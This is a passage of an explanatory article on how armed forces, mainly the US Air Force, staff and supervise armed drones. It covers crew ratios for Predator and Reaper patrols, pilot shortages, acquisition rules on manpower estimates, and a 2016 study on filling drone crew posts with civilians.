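# Staffing and human supervision of unmanned weapons in military procurement

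## What counts as staffing, and how a purchase fixes it

An unmanned weapon is an armed aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no person on board. People elsewhere steer it or give it tasks, watch the pictures it sends back, decide whether it may attack, and repair it when it returns. Armed forces have bought them in quantity since the early 2000s. The best known are large American drones such as the Predator and the Reaper. In Ukraine, both sides now use small, cheap drones in enormous numbers.

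Staffing means how many people a buyer assigns to an unmanned weapon, their rank and training, and what each of them does. It affects the budget because salaries continue for as long as the weapon is in service. It may also affect civilians near a target, since some of the staff are in a position to notice a child in the picture or the wrong house. Most of the public record and vocabulary on the subject is American.

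"Unmanned" describes the vehicle, not the organisation around it. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, quotes the official definition of an unmanned aircraft system, whose components include "the necessary equipment, network, and personnel to control an unmanned ...". In 2014 General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, refused to use either "drone" or "unmanned aerial systems" because the aircraft are remotely piloted.

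### The jobs behind one armed drone

Norton reduces the work to four generic jobs: pilot or operator, sensor operator, intelligence analyst and maintainer. The list is longer for a drone big enough to carry missiles and fly by satellite link.

- The pilot flies the aircraft or, where the flying is largely automatic, sets its route and watches over it.
- The sensor operator aims the cameras and, in an attack, holds a laser on the target until the missile arrives.
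- The mission intelligence coordinator works with the crew and passes information between them and analysts elsewhere.
- Screeners are intelligence analysts who watch the video, often from another base, and report to the crew what it shows.
- The launch and recovery crew works near the runway. It handles take-off and landing and gives control to the mission crew in between.
- Maintainers look after the aircraft, and also the control station, cameras, weapons, radios and data links, each of which has its own technicians.
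- A commander holds the authority to approve an attack.
- A legal adviser tells the commander whether the planned attack is lawful.

On many small drones, one person does the first two jobs. An enlisted pilot can fly, but under US law only an officer can hold command.

Any headcount depends on which jobs it includes. Norton excluded maintainers and intelligence analysts as too large a subject, along with security, transport and other support staff. That is fair for a study of who should fly the aircraft, but it means the study's savings concern only one part of the workforce. They don't account for the screeners, whose reports can determine whether a crew mistakes a farmer for a fighter.

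### Three different numbers

Discussions of drone staffing mix up three figures. The first is the number of people on duty for a vehicle in flight. The second is the number a force must employ to keep one drone over its assigned area around the clock, an arrangement the US Air Force calls a combat air patrol, or orbit. The third is the number of vehicles one operator controls at once, written as an operator-to-vehicle ratio such as 1:1 or 1:4.

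To keep seats filled around the clock, a force must employ far more people than are on shift at any moment. The figures in this example are invented but plausible. A week has 168 hours. If each person spends 30 of them on shift after leave, training and paperwork, a seat that must never be empty takes 168 ÷ 30 = 5.6 people. If the drone needs six such seats, for a pilot, a sensor operator, a coordinator and three screeners, the force must employ about 34 people to keep six at work.

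Now let one pilot fly four drones at once. Each drone uses a quarter of a pilot's seat, so the six seats become 5.25 and the 34 people become about 29. The operator-to-vehicle ratio has improved fourfold and the workforce has shrunk by an eighth. In general, the number employed for each orbit is

E = (168 / h) × Σ (sⱼ / kⱼ)

where h is the weekly hours each person spends on shift, sⱼ the number of seats for job j, and kⱼ the number of vehicles that each of those seats serves. Raising k for the pilot alone leaves every other term untouched. Maintainers fall outside the formula altogether, because the need for them follows the number of aircraft and the hours flown.

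The Air Force's crew ratio, such as the 10:1 for Predator and Reaper, measures how many people are employed. It counts the full crews on the payroll for each orbit, most of whom are asleep, in training or on leave at any given hour. A promise of "one operator for four aircraft" instead describes a single job at a single moment, and nobody can convert it into a number of salaries without the other terms.

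### Kinds of supervision

How many vehicles one person can handle depends on what that person has to do. The arrangements fall into roughly four types, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, makes similar distinctions.

Under direct control, a person steers the vehicle and fires the weapon. This takes continuous attention, so each vehicle in the air needs at least one operator, and more if the flight lasts longer than a shift.

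In the next arrangement, the vehicle flies itself and may pick out possible targets, but a person must approve each attack. This is a form of what engineers call supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and steps in when needed. The person's workload now comes from making decisions. If each drone requires three decisions an hour and each decision takes five minutes, one drone takes up a quarter of a person's time and four take up all of it. A queue forms well before there are four drones, because the decisions come in bunches. The buyer can shorten the queue by adding people, using fewer drones, or allowing less time for each decision.

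Under a veto system, the machine signals what it is about to attack and goes ahead unless someone stops it. The operator needs time to examine each planned attack, even though they have to intervene only in exceptional cases, so a veto may save fewer staff than it appears to. If two drones signal attacks within the same thirty seconds, one person can properly examine only one of them. An overloaded operator who has only a veto lets attacks through, whereas one who must approve each attack delays them.

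A weapon that nobody supervises after launch needs no staff during its flight. The work is done before launch by the people who plan the mission, check the target data, load the weapon, and decide where and for how long it may search. The saving comes from their being able to prepare many weapons in a day, but they cannot react to a bus that arrives after launch.

One aircraft can combine these arrangements. A drone may take off, navigate and land by itself while its crew approves every shot, so calling a system "autonomous" is not enough to establish its staffing without specifying which task it does alone.

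### How a purchase fixes the number

The buyer has largely settled how many people will staff an unmanned vehicle before a unit receives its first one. By then, engineers have built a control station with a certain number of seats and screens, and planners have budgeted for a certain number of posts and training places. Those choices start from an estimate of workload, which covers the tasks involved, how long they take, and which of them the machine will do.

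In the United States, the resulting count is called the manpower estimate. For years, an earlier law, the U.S. Code's *Independent cost estimates; operational manpower requirements*, barred the secretary of defense from approving the development or production of a major weapon programme before considering a manpower estimate and an estimate of the full life-cycle cost. The cost estimate had to come from an office outside the control of the military department that wanted the weapon. The secretary had to consider these figures, but the law did not require the programme to meet them.

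Current US law requires staffing estimates under two provisions, both published on govinfo, the US government's online publisher of laws. The first requires the independent cost estimate to include "trained manpower to operate, maintain, and support the program", whichever budget pays for it. The second, on planning for a system's upkeep, requires an estimate of the number of people needed to operate and maintain it, including military personnel, federal employees, contractors and staff from host countries. Counting staff across all budgets matters for drones because a service could otherwise present a small flight crew and leave the screeners in an intelligence agency's budget. However, these rules are for large programmes, and a purchase of small, cheap drones may well fall below the threshold.

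The staffing count then affects the estimated price. AcqNotes' *manpower estimates*, a practitioners' guide that still cites the older law, advises programme offices to keep the estimate consistent with the staffing levels in both the assessment of whether the service can afford the system and the technical description that cost analysts use. So an assumption such as "one operator will supervise four vehicles" can pass from an engineer's workload analysis into the budget before anyone has tested it with real operators. If the automation later performs worse than expected, the unit has to borrow people or do the work with too few.

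Human systems integration is the part of the process that should catch such an error. It means designing equipment around its users, including how many there are and how much each can handle. Under the acquisition policy of the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, the aim is to "optimize total system performance and total ownership costs". The official in charge of the programme has to trade performance off against cost.

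The reason people loom so large in that trade is simple. Leaving out discounting and inflation, the life-cycle cost of a fleet is

C = D + nP + T × (Σ Nᵢwᵢ + O)

where D is development, n the number of vehicles, P the price of each, T the years in service, Nᵢ the number of people in category i, wᵢ the yearly cost of one of them, and O fuel, parts and other running costs. The buyer pays nP once. The wage bill comes back every year.

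Norton gives yearly cost differences between ranks, taken from the Pentagon's own costing tool. Replacing a captain with a staff sergeant saves $56,879 a year. Over twenty years, that is about $1.14 million for one post, or about $6.4 million for a seat occupied day and night by the 5.6 people assumed above. These savings come from the change of rank alone, while removing the seat saves the whole wage. The tool covers annual costs and omits what a service spends on training and keeping people over a career.

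A service that cannot recruit enough pilots has a reason to reduce the number it needs, whatever they cost. *Ghost in the Machine*, Ferguson's essay on the human side of unmanned war, points out that the US armed forces missed their 2023 recruiting goals by a combined 41,000 people, and that the active force had fallen to 1.28 million by 2024. Meanwhile, nearly 40 percent of the 2025 budget request was for developing and buying weapons and equipment.

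### Two rules that pull against each other

Norton took two sentences from Pentagon policy as guiding principles. The first, from Department of Defense Directive 1100.4, *Guidance for Manpower Management* (2005), requires the armed forces to meet national objectives "with a minimum of manpower", organised for the greatest effectiveness and combat power. The directive also calls for the "least costly mix of personnel (military, civilian and contract)" that military requirements allow, and tells the services to consider, early in a purchase, what personnel they can afford. The second is from Instruction 1100.22, which covers workforce mix (how jobs are divided among officers, enlisted personnel, civilian officials and contractors). It states that risk mitigation "shall take precedence over cost savings when necessary" to keep appropriate control of government operations and missions, and to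 preserve core capabilities and readiness.

Both documents are old but still in force. The Department of War's *DoW Directives*, a list with entries as late as June 2026, shows Directive 1100.4 dated 12 February 2005, with no changes since. The directive still cites the manpower-estimate law by its former section number. The Department of War's *DoW Instructions*, current to the end of August 2026, lists Instruction 1100.22 of April 2010 with one change, from December 2017. Norton quoted the instruction as it stood before that change. The statute behind the risk rule was also in force in September 2025. Under the heading "Risk Mitigation Over Cost", the U.S. Code's *General policy for total force management* gives a workforce of sufficient size and appropriate mix precedence over cost.

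Whether the two rules conflict depends on how a programme's objectives are written. The full text of Directive 1100.4 defines the minimum as the lowest level "necessary to accomplish mission and performance objectives", so a programme that needs twelve people to meet its objectives may have twelve. If a drone programme's objectives cover only hours on station, area covered and targets struck, a second screener who would catch a mistaken identification once in a few hundred missions is surplus to that minimum. Adding a limit on mistaken identifications to the objectives would make the screener part of the minimum.

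The risk rule does not settle this either, because it names only risks to the government's own control, capability and readiness. The wording does not require "appropriate control" of a mission to include not killing bystanders, though a commander might well read it that way. (In Directive 1100.4, "civilian" refers throughout to employees out of uniform.) JTF CapMed (2011), the command that then ran the large military hospitals around Washington, issued a more specific edition of the rule, which also covers the people the command's work affects. Under that edition, reducing risk comes before saving money where necessary to maintain control of operations, missions "and patient safety".

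In practice, the department follows the written rules loosely. Once a job does not have to go to someone in uniform, Instruction 1100.22 assigns it to the cheapest eligible type of worker, according to IDA's *Balancing the Total Force*. But the paper also finds that the department habitually favours military personnel for jobs civilians would do more efficiently. *Optimizing Total Force Management*, from CNA, another research centre that serves the Pentagon, draws on interviews with specialists and finds that different parts of the department apply the instruction inconsistently. Some of those specialists also regretted the end of formal competitions between public and private providers, which had at least produced cost comparisons. Two drone programmes with the same workload can therefore be staffed by different types of worker, for reasons that have little to do with either rule.

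### Why one side of the trade has a price

A planner can price the removal of one post in a few minutes by multiplying the yearly cost in the pay table by the number of years in the programme plan. The result goes into the budget as a saving. The official acquisition guide, DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, lists what the independent estimate must contain: development, procurement, construction, operations and support, disposal, and trained manpower. The list has no category for harm to people on the ground, which falls on someone outside the programme, usually in another country.

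To estimate that harm, the planner would need to know how likely a strike is to hit civilians with the post filled and with it empty. Even which likelihood is higher is debatable. Ferguson contends that wars with more machines and fewer soldiers may endanger civilians more, partly because such wars would be easier to start and harder to stop. That claim draws on history and political theory and concerns whole wars, so it doesn't provide an estimate for a single post in a control station. Ferguson also cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who expects that autonomous machines could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. If Arkin is right about some task, removing the person from it could reduce harm.

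Even a force determined to measure how crew size affects civilian harm would find it hard. Suppose that 2 percent of strikes harm civilians with a full crew and 3 percent with a smaller one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, an analyst would need about 3,800 strikes with each crew size. The strikes would have to be alike in every other respect, and investigators would have to establish reliably who was hit in each one. In practice, crew sizes change together with the aircraft, the enemy and the rules for opening fire, and investigators often cannot reach the site.

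## Predator and Reaper: ten crews for each patrol

For more than a decade, the US Air Force flew more Predator and Reaper patrols than it had crews for. In fiscal year 2006 it sustained 12 patrols, all with pilots on loan from crewed aircraft. It planned to reach 21 Predator patrols by 2010, but commanders in the field were already asking for more in 2007. In 2010 the secretary of defense told it to fund enough people for 65 patrols by fiscal 2013. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this history in *Air Force* (2014).

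To find the crews, the Air Force lengthened the tours of borrowed pilots and then extended them indefinitely. It called up reservists, put off opening an advanced weapons school, and sent instructors from the training unit to fly missions. Using instructors this way worsened the shortage because they weren't training new crews while they flew. In 2008 the service had about 400 drone pilots of every kind. It flew 33 patrols that year, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), so it had about 12 pilots per patrol, including those in schools and offices. The Air Force later calculated that it needed about 25 per patrol.

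The Air Force added patrols, but demand grew faster. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2016), Lieutenant General Robert Otto, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, recalled that around 2005 five patrols had met 56 percent of US Central Command's requirement for video. In late 2015, 61 patrols met about 25 percent. By those figures, the requirement had grown from about 9 patrols to about 244, so the Air Force needed every new crew it could train.

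Congress kept adding aircraft despite a shortage of pilots. General Herbert Carlisle, head of the command responsible for the Predator and Reaper force, told senators in March 2016 that he was more than 200 pilots short. In the same statement, *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Enterprise* (Carlisle, 2016), he thanked Congress for adding 16 Reapers over two years.

### Where the ten came from

The Air Force first set the crew ratio at 10:1, based on squadron commanders' experience. The Office of the Secretary of Defense worried that this was too high, so in 2008 the Air Force's manpower agency studied Predator squadrons and recommended 9:1. The Air Force kept 10:1 anyway and also applied it to the Reaper, which the agency had not studied.

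But GAO found that the Air Force's study did not cover launching and recovering aircraft, flight-safety evaluations or the commander's support staff. Headquarters officials told the auditors that the ratio should probably go up, but that updating it had not been a top priority. The Air Force therefore spent years trying to reach a ratio that was probably too low for the job, even though it was higher than the study recommended.

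Norton explains that 10:1 means ten pilots and ten sensor operators for each patrol. A standard active-duty squadron flies five patrols, so it needs 50 of each. For the Global Hawk, a larger, unarmed surveillance drone, the ratio is 15:1. GAO doubted whether that figure was right either, since the 2008 study had not looked at Global Hawk squadrons.

The 10:1 crew ratio accounts for less than half of the pilots the Air Force said it needed. Sixty-five patrols at that ratio need 650 pilots, but the Air Force put its total requirement at 1,600 to 1,650 because it also needed commanders, instructors and headquarters staff. GAO counted 175 training posts and 111 staff posts in December 2013. More than 600 pilots remain unexplained, and the Global Hawk's higher ratio would account for only a few of them.

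### What the ratio means in hours

A year has 8,760 hours. If ten people share a seat that is never empty, each spends 876 hours a year at the controls, or about 17 a week. With r crews for each patrol, the figure is 8,760 ÷ r hours a year. Each person's year must also cover briefings, handovers, training and leave.

| Crew ratio | Hours at the controls per year | Per week, over the whole year | Per week, with six weeks away for leave and courses |
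|---|---|---|---|
| 6:1 | 1,460 | 28 | 32 |
| 8:1 | 1,095 | 21 | 24 |
| 10:1 | 876 | 17 | 19 |
| 12:1 | 730 | 14 | 16 |
| 15:1 | 584 | 11 | 13 |

Cutting the ratio from ten crews per patrol to eight adds 219 hours to each person's yearly workload, while raising it from ten to twelve removes only 146. A squadron with five patrols would need ten more pilots and ten more sensor operators to reach 12:1.

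Squadrons had fewer than ten crews for each patrol. Air Force records that GAO examined in 2014 showed the ratio varying between 7:1 and 8.5:1, and officials said it had at times fallen to 6:1. At 7:1 to 8.5:1, around-the-clock flying would give each pilot between 1,030 and 1,250 hours a year. Yet Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James put the 2015 average at 850 to 900 hours, almost exactly what a 10:1 ratio would give.

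One likely reason for the mismatch is that patrols had gaps. Carlisle described sorties of up to 22 hours, less than a full day. In fiscal 2013 the Predator and Reaper fleets together flew just over 300,000 hours, enough to keep about 34 aircraft in the air all year, but the goal for that year was 65 patrols. So 8,760 hours a year is the maximum for a patrol, and some flew far fewer.

The work schedule is harder to reconcile with the average. According to Carlisle, crews worked ten-hour days in a nine-day cycle of six days flying, one on other duties and two off, which comes to about 243 flying days a year before leave. At 876 hours a year, that is only 3.6 hours per flying day, whereas crew members told GAO in 2020 about sitting at the controls for 8, 10 or 12 hours. Either crews often relieved each other during a shift, or the average includes many pilots who hardly flew because they were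 on courses, on leave or doing other jobs.

### Ten people for a drone, 1.5 for a crewed aircraft

In 2018 Lieutenant General Steven Kwast, the head of Air Force training, said that drones took too many people. *AETC Working to Reduce Number of Airmen Required to Fly RPAs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports Kwast saying that it takes ten people to fly one drone, while squadrons of crewed aircraft work at a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The first operational Predators had needed 13. Kwast was concerned about cost and warned that an adversary with cheaper forces could outspend the United States (Pawlyk 2018, *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs*).

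The figure of ten crews is for a patrol, which runs day and night, while the figure of 1.5 is for a single aircraft, and a fighter spends most of the day on the ground. GAO counts about four drones per patrol, three in the theatre and one at home for training, so ten crews per patrol is about 2.5 per aircraft. That is still more than 1.5, but the gap is much smaller than the one Kwast described.

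The length of the flights explains much of the rest. A fighter keeps the same crew for the whole flight because the crew is on board. A Reaper often stays up for more than 20 hours, which is longer than one crew can work, so each flight uses at least two crews in succession, or three if they work eight-hour shifts.

Counting by hours in the air reverses the comparison. James said that drone pilots flew four times as many hours as pilots of crewed aircraft, which means that pilots of crewed aircraft flew about 220 hours a year. At that rate, it would take about 40 pilots to keep one pilot's seat in a crewed aircraft occupied all year. The estimate is rough, since those pilots would fly more in a major war.

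In a footnote, Norton makes another comparison, treating the 20 people behind one patrol as a single crew. An AC-130H gunship has a crew of 14, and the E-8C, a radar plane that tracks vehicles on the ground, carries 21 to 34 people, depending on the length of the mission. This comparison is also uneven, because it counts people on the payroll for the patrol but only people on board for the other two aircraft. But the gunship and the radar plane also need spare crews, and they spend far less time in the air.

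Kwast did have a point about total staffing. Carlisle had almost 8,000 airmen working only on the Predator and Reaper in 2016, about 133 for each of 60 patrols. Ten pilots are less than 8 percent of that, so most of the staffing Kwast wanted to save was for work other than flying.

### Running below the ratio

An Air Force instruction warned that too low a crew ratio reduces combat capability and flight safety. The Air Force sometimes cited its crew ratios when it turned down requests for more patrols. The Joint Staff, which settles such disputes, overruled some of those refusals. Overruling them was easier because the Air Force had set an optimum ratio but no minimum, so nobody could say at what ratio the risk became unacceptable.

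The crews worked longer hours to make up the difference. In Air Force surveys that GAO cites, more than 57 percent of respondents in drone squadrons worked over 50 hours a week. Pilots described shifts that kept rotating between day and night, and tours that lasted more than six years when three or four was normal. Air Force researchers told GAO that more staff would reduce stress more than anything else.

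Training suffered as well. One unit logged around 19,600 combat hours and about 940 training hours in fiscal 2013. In 2015 GAO checked the records of seven units and found that, on average, 35 percent of their pilots had completed training for all their required missions. Pilots in all seven focus groups blamed the shortage of pilots. The sample was small and GAO did not present it as typical of the force, but the explanation is consistent with the hours, since a squadron that needs all its pilots for patrols has none free to train.

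The Air Force was training about 190 drone pilots a year when it needed 300, because it lacked instructors and could not take pilots off missions to teach. The cost of training was not the obstacle. Norton puts the cost of undergraduate training at $70,446 for a drone pilot and $1,463,797 for a fighter pilot, so training the ten drone pilots for a patrol costs less than half as much as training one fighter pilot. Neither figure includes learning to fly a particular combat aircraft.

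### Pay, fewer patrols and a new minimum

By 2015 pilots were leaving faster than the Air Force could replace them. Otto said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Do You Spell Relief?* that the force was losing a net four pilots a month, and therefore another patrol every two months. Those figures imply eight pilots per patrol, close to the actual ratio GAO had found.

The Air Force first tried to keep drone pilots by offering them more money. It raised their monthly flight pay from $650 to $1,500 and developed a retention bonus of $15,000, which later rose to $25,000 a year and then to $35,000. From fiscal 2017 to 2019, 60 to 64 percent of eligible drone pilots took the bonus. In 2019, 53 percent of those who had flown only drones accepted it, compared with 75 percent of those who had come from crewed aircraft. These rates are an imperfect measure of retention because some pilots decline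 the bonus but stay in the service.

Cutting the number of patrols was a faster way to raise the number of pilots per patrol, at least on paper. In April 2015 the secretary of defense lowered the Air Force's target from 65 patrols to 60. If the Air Force had eight pilots for each of 65 patrols, spreading the same 520 pilots over 60 patrols would give each one about 8.7. The Air Force could also send some pilots back to the training unit as instructors.

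The Pentagon did not reduce the total, however. It asked the Army for 16 patrols and had contractors fly another 10 with government-owned aircraft, for a combined 86. Contract patrols spare the Air Force's crews but still need qualified people, many of whom were in the Air Force. GAO later heard that companies were offering experienced sensor operators more than $100,000 a year. One senior officer complained that the Air Force had become a pipeline for contractors.

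In late 2015 the Air Force finally set a minimum crew ratio. It chose 10:1, which had previously been the optimum, according to GAO's follow-up on the recommendations in *Air Force*. A few weeks later, in December, the command responsible for the drones asked for $3 billion over five years to double the number of pilots and sensor operators and buy 75 more Reapers. A 2017 manpower standard updated the ratios and added the support staff missing from the 2008 study.

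The Air Force did not have enough people to meet its minimum. In August 2015 it had 908 active-duty pilots for 1,168 funded Predator and Reaper posts, a gap of 22 percent. By September 2019 it had 1,320 pilots, but the number of posts had grown to 1,652 and the gap was still 20 percent. The gap for sensor operators grew from under 10 percent in fiscal 2016 to 28 percent. The requirement kept rising because the Air Force was trying to give its crews more rest, which takes more crews. GAO reported in 2019 that the number of drone pilots required had risen 76 percent since fiscal 2013, while the requirement for fighter pilots had hardly changed.

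The main training unit, at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, was still the bottleneck. The Air Force had based its instructor requirement on a 2009 course of 49 training days, but by 2019 the course took 83. Even by that outdated requirement, the unit had only 110 of its 147 pilot instructors and 82 of its 141 sensor-operator instructors. Contractors taught 53 percent of the instruction and active-duty staff taught 27 percent. Nobody taught the remaining 20 percent. Commanders responded by suspending about 15 percent of the training.

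The most ambitious attempt to improve the ratio was an Air Force policy called combat-to-dwell. Most troops deploy, fight and come home, but drone crews fought from home and never had a break. Under the policy, squadrons would take turns away from combat to train and rest. The 2015 plan was for one day off combat duty for every two days on it. If each patrol still needs ten crews on combat duty and a third of all crews are always off it, the Air Force has to employ 15 crews per patrol.

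The Air Force's chief of staff approved the policy in January 2017, with full implementation due in 2024. Documents that GAO reviewed in June 2024 showed that it was in place. In the follow-up to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), officials attributed this to high retention and "reduced requirements". As in 2015, part of the solution was to reduce the demands on crews.

### Fewer Reapers and a cheaper successor

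By 2026 the Air Force was more visibly short of aircraft than of crews. It had retired the Predator in 2018. Stassis (2026) reported in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans* that the Reaper fleet had shrunk by more than half since fiscal 2022, to about 135 aircraft in mid-May 2026.

The war with Iran accounts for only part of the decline. TechRadar's *$1.3 billion lost as 45 US MQ-9 Reaper drones were decimated* put losses in the war at 45 Reapers as of August 2026, about a quarter of the pre-war fleet. If both counts cover the same aircraft, the fleet shrank from more than 270 in 2022 to about 180 before the war, so retirements and earlier losses removed more Reapers than the war did. General Atomics, the manufacturer, has closed the production line and would need two to three years to restart it. Legislation before Congress would halt further retirements.

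At four aircraft per patrol, 135 Reapers can sustain about 33 patrols, a little over half the number in 2015. At ten pilots per patrol, those would need 330 pilots, or about 500 if a third of the force is not flying patrols. The Air Force had 1,320 pilots in 2019. If most of them have stayed, it may have more crews than it can use, even after excluding instructors and staff.

The US Air Force now wants to replace the Reaper quickly. *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran* (Novelly, 2026) describes the planned Massed Modular Aircraft, with an airframe costing $10 million before sensors and other systems. The new drone is meant to be cheaper and more expendable than the Reaper (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses*).

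When an aircraft is cheaper, its crew makes up a larger share of the total cost. TechRadar's figures imply about $29 million for each lost Reaper, or $116 million for the four that support a patrol. Four of the new airframes would cost $40 million. If each of the 20 pilots and sensor operators cost $150,000 a year, a figure invented for this example, they would cost $60 million over twenty years. That is about half the price of the four Reapers but one and a half times the price of the four new airframes. If the Air Force also wants many more aircraft in the air at once, ten crews per patrol will be very hard to afford, and the pressure to have each person supervise several aircraft will grow.

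### Civilian safety and the ratio

The stated reasons for the ratio do not include civilian safety. The Air Force instruction cites combat capability and flight safety. GAO's recommendation for a minimum cites risk to "accomplishing the mission and ensuring safety", and the auditors were satisfied once the Air Force adopted 10:1. Other arguments for more crews concerned fatigue, family life and resignations. In his statement to the Senate, Carlisle mentions a civilian population once, when he explains why a drone's ability to circle unseen above one is useful.

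One pilot and one sensor operator are at the controls when a missile is fired, whether the squadron has six crews per patrol or twelve. The ratio affects how rested and practised they are, which could plausibly affect the safety of people near the target. In 12 of GAO's 14 focus groups in 2020, participants said it was difficult to get enough sleep. One participant described an informal survey in which people on long spells of night duty were sleeping three or four hours and then flying combat missions for 8 to 12 hours.

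The most direct account of tiredness affecting judgement comes from the screeners, the analysts who watched drone video at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia. They worked up to 14 hours a day, six days in a row. One of them told *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that after a few days of this, their ability to think critically about what they were seeing began to deteriorate. In October 2015 the base limited them to ten hours a day and four days in a row. Their commander found them fresher and more capable, but this impression wasn't backed by a count of mistakes before and after the change. The crew ratio doesn't count these analysts, so the Air Force could have met its 10:1 minimum in every squadron while they went on working 14-hour days.

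## The 2016 staffing study: cheaper people instead of fewer people

A force can also cut the cost of its drone crews by keeping every post and filling some with cheaper people. Two Pentagon offices, one for acquisition and one for personnel, asked the Institute for Defense Analyses to look for such savings. Norton, then an Air Force lieutenant colonel, wrote the resulting study. He accepts the figure of ten crews for each Predator and Reaper patrol and considers who else could serve in them.

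### Three questions about each part of a flight

A large drone's crew can change in mid-flight, so different kinds of worker can handle different parts of the flight. Norton estimated that using a weapon, including the preparation and the radio calls, may take one hour of a 22-hour flight, and wondered whether somebody cheaper could fly the other 95 percent.

Norton divided a flight into launch and recovery, transit to and from the target area, surveillance, support for ground troops, and the use of weapons. Norton then applied a decision tree with three questions to each part.

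- Is the task inherently governmental? This is the official term for work "so intimately related to the public interest" that only federal personnel may do it. If it applies, contractors are ruled out.
- Does the job need someone in uniform? It does if the person fires or guides a weapon, or directly supports troops who are fighting or may soon be. It also does if the host country has agreed to admit only military personnel.
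- Is the risk acceptable for a civilian? The commander judges how likely the place is to come under attack, and whether the staff might have to pick up a gun.

When more than one kind of worker qualifies for a job, the choice depends on cost. Civil servants and soldiers may do any work a contractor may do, but contractors may not do all the work that civil servants and soldiers may do.

Norton concluded that civilians could handle launch and recovery at a secure base, because the work resembles ordinary civil aviation, but not with a Marine infantry unit in the field. Norton reached the same conclusion about transit and surveillance, though the reasoning on surveillance is thin. Norton inferred that surveillance cannot be inherently governmental because the government already pays contractors to do it, which assumes that the current practice is proper when that was the question at issue.

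Norton's study is inconsistent about whether civilians may support troops in combat. Under its definition, a crew that directly supports troops in combat must be in uniform. Later, the study opens the same task to civil servants if they work from a safe base in the United States, and closes only the use of weapons to civilians. The difference matters because Reaper crews spend much of their time watching over raids and convoys. Under the stricter reading, a civilian crew would have to hand over the controls whenever the troops below were likely to meet the enemy.

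### What the savings amount to

The Air Force had 15 launch and recovery teams for its Predators and Reapers, each with five pilots and five sensor operators. Making all 150 posts civilian would save $11.7 million a year, but some teams work in dangerous places or in countries that insist on military personnel. Norton therefore assumed four all-military teams, three all-civilian teams and eight mixed ones. The split was illustrative, because Norton had not analysed what each team needed.

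For operations based in the United States, Norton first considered using civilian crews for transit. A drone that takes two hours to reach its area and two to return spends 18 percent of a 22-hour flight in transit, which is work for about seven of the 40 pilots who staff four patrols. But seven crews could not cover transits at all hours, so Norton instead proposed making the posts for one patrol in each squadron civilian, or ten pilots and ten sensor operators.

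| Change | Posts affected | Saving per year | Saving over the five-year budget plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians in launch and recovery | 74 of 150 | $5.1 million | $25.65 million |
| Civilians in ten squadrons in the United States | 200 of 1,080 | $13.65 million | $68.3 million |
| Enlisted pilots in the same ten squadrons | 300 of 500 pilots | $18.2 million | $91 million |

Very little of the saving from replacing officers with civilians comes from basic pay. In Norton's cost tables, an Air Force captain costs the whole federal government $186,062 a year, and the civil servant who would replace the captain costs $97,385. Their basic pay differs by about $7,400. Most of the remaining gap comes from the captain's housing allowance, pension, health care and veterans' benefits.

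The Air Force might not be able to hire civilians at the salaries the study assumed. The cost tables list a basic salary of $31,401 for a civilian sensor operator, while companies later offered experienced operators $100,000 or more. Norton acknowledged that shift work, unattractive locations and competition from private employers could make hiring difficult, but left these factors out of the calculation. If the government had to match the companies' offers, a civilian sensor operator could cost more than the sergeant they replaced.

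Even if fully realised, the savings from the two civilian options would total about $94 million over five years, or $18.8 million a year. Only about three-quarters of that would go to the Pentagon, because other parts of the government pay some of the cost of military pensions and veterans' benefits. The crews of the ten squadrons cost about $176 million a year, and the option for US-based operations would cut that by nearly 8 percent.

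The savings are much smaller compared with the cost of the whole programme. If each of the almost 8,000 airmen who worked on the Predator and Reaper in 2016 cost as much as a staff sergeant, about $132,000 a year, together they would cost $1.06 billion a year. Norton's civilian options would save less than 2 percent of that total, which excludes aircraft, fuel and satellite links. The $3 billion expansion that the Air Force had requested in December 2015 would cost about 30 times what these options would save. Norton recommended studying maintainers and intelligence analysts next, who make up most of the workforce.

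At least one of the study's larger figures looks wrong. Norton estimated that replacing all 1,418 of the Air Force's drone officers with warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between enlisted personnel and other officers, would save "a conservative $110 million annually". But in the squadron Norton priced, the change saves about $1.3 million across 55 posts, or $24,000 each. At that rate, replacing all 1,418 officers would save about $34 million. The Air Force would also have to create a warrant officer corps, which it had lacked since 1959.

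### Why the person who fires must be in uniform

Norton kept one restriction, that whoever fires a weapon or guides it to the target with a laser must be a member of the military. This comes from the Pentagon's instruction on workforce mix, which reserves a post for the military if its mission includes the planned use of destructive force. The instruction gives drone operators as an example and applies wherever they work, including at control stations in the United States.

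Dropping the restriction would save more than anything in the table. Norton's civilian posts save about $68,000 each. At that rate, converting the other 88 posts in each of the ten squadrons would save roughly another $60 million a year, or slightly less, since an officer would still have to command each one.

If civilians fired the weapons, the commander would lose much of their control over the person firing. Service members must obey every lawful order and cannot resign in the middle of an operation. Civilians arguably can resign, because the articles of military law on desertion and absence without leave apply to members of the armed forces. A commander can direct contractors only within the terms of their contract, and must go through a contracting officer to deal with their employer. The instruction also ties combat to accountability for obeying the law of war, and that accountability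 is harder to enforce through a company. The civilians would also lose protection, since an enemy may lawfully attack a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities.

These are good reasons, but they concern obedience and accountability more than accuracy. A contractor who left the Air Force last year may be better than a new lieutenant at telling civilians from fighters.

The restriction covers the person who releases the weapon, the person who keeps the laser on the target and the aircraft's commander, but not the people who identify the target. Norton left analysts to the rules of their own profession and noted that civil servants already worked as video analysts. A civilian may therefore tell the crew that the men on a roof are carrying rifles, but may not fire at them.

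### Changing crews over a target

If civilians are flying when a target appears, a uniformed crew has to take over before anyone can fire. Crews routinely hand over at the end of a shift, when they can wait for a quiet moment and talk through what they have seen, but a handover to fire a missile would come when the scene is changing fastest.

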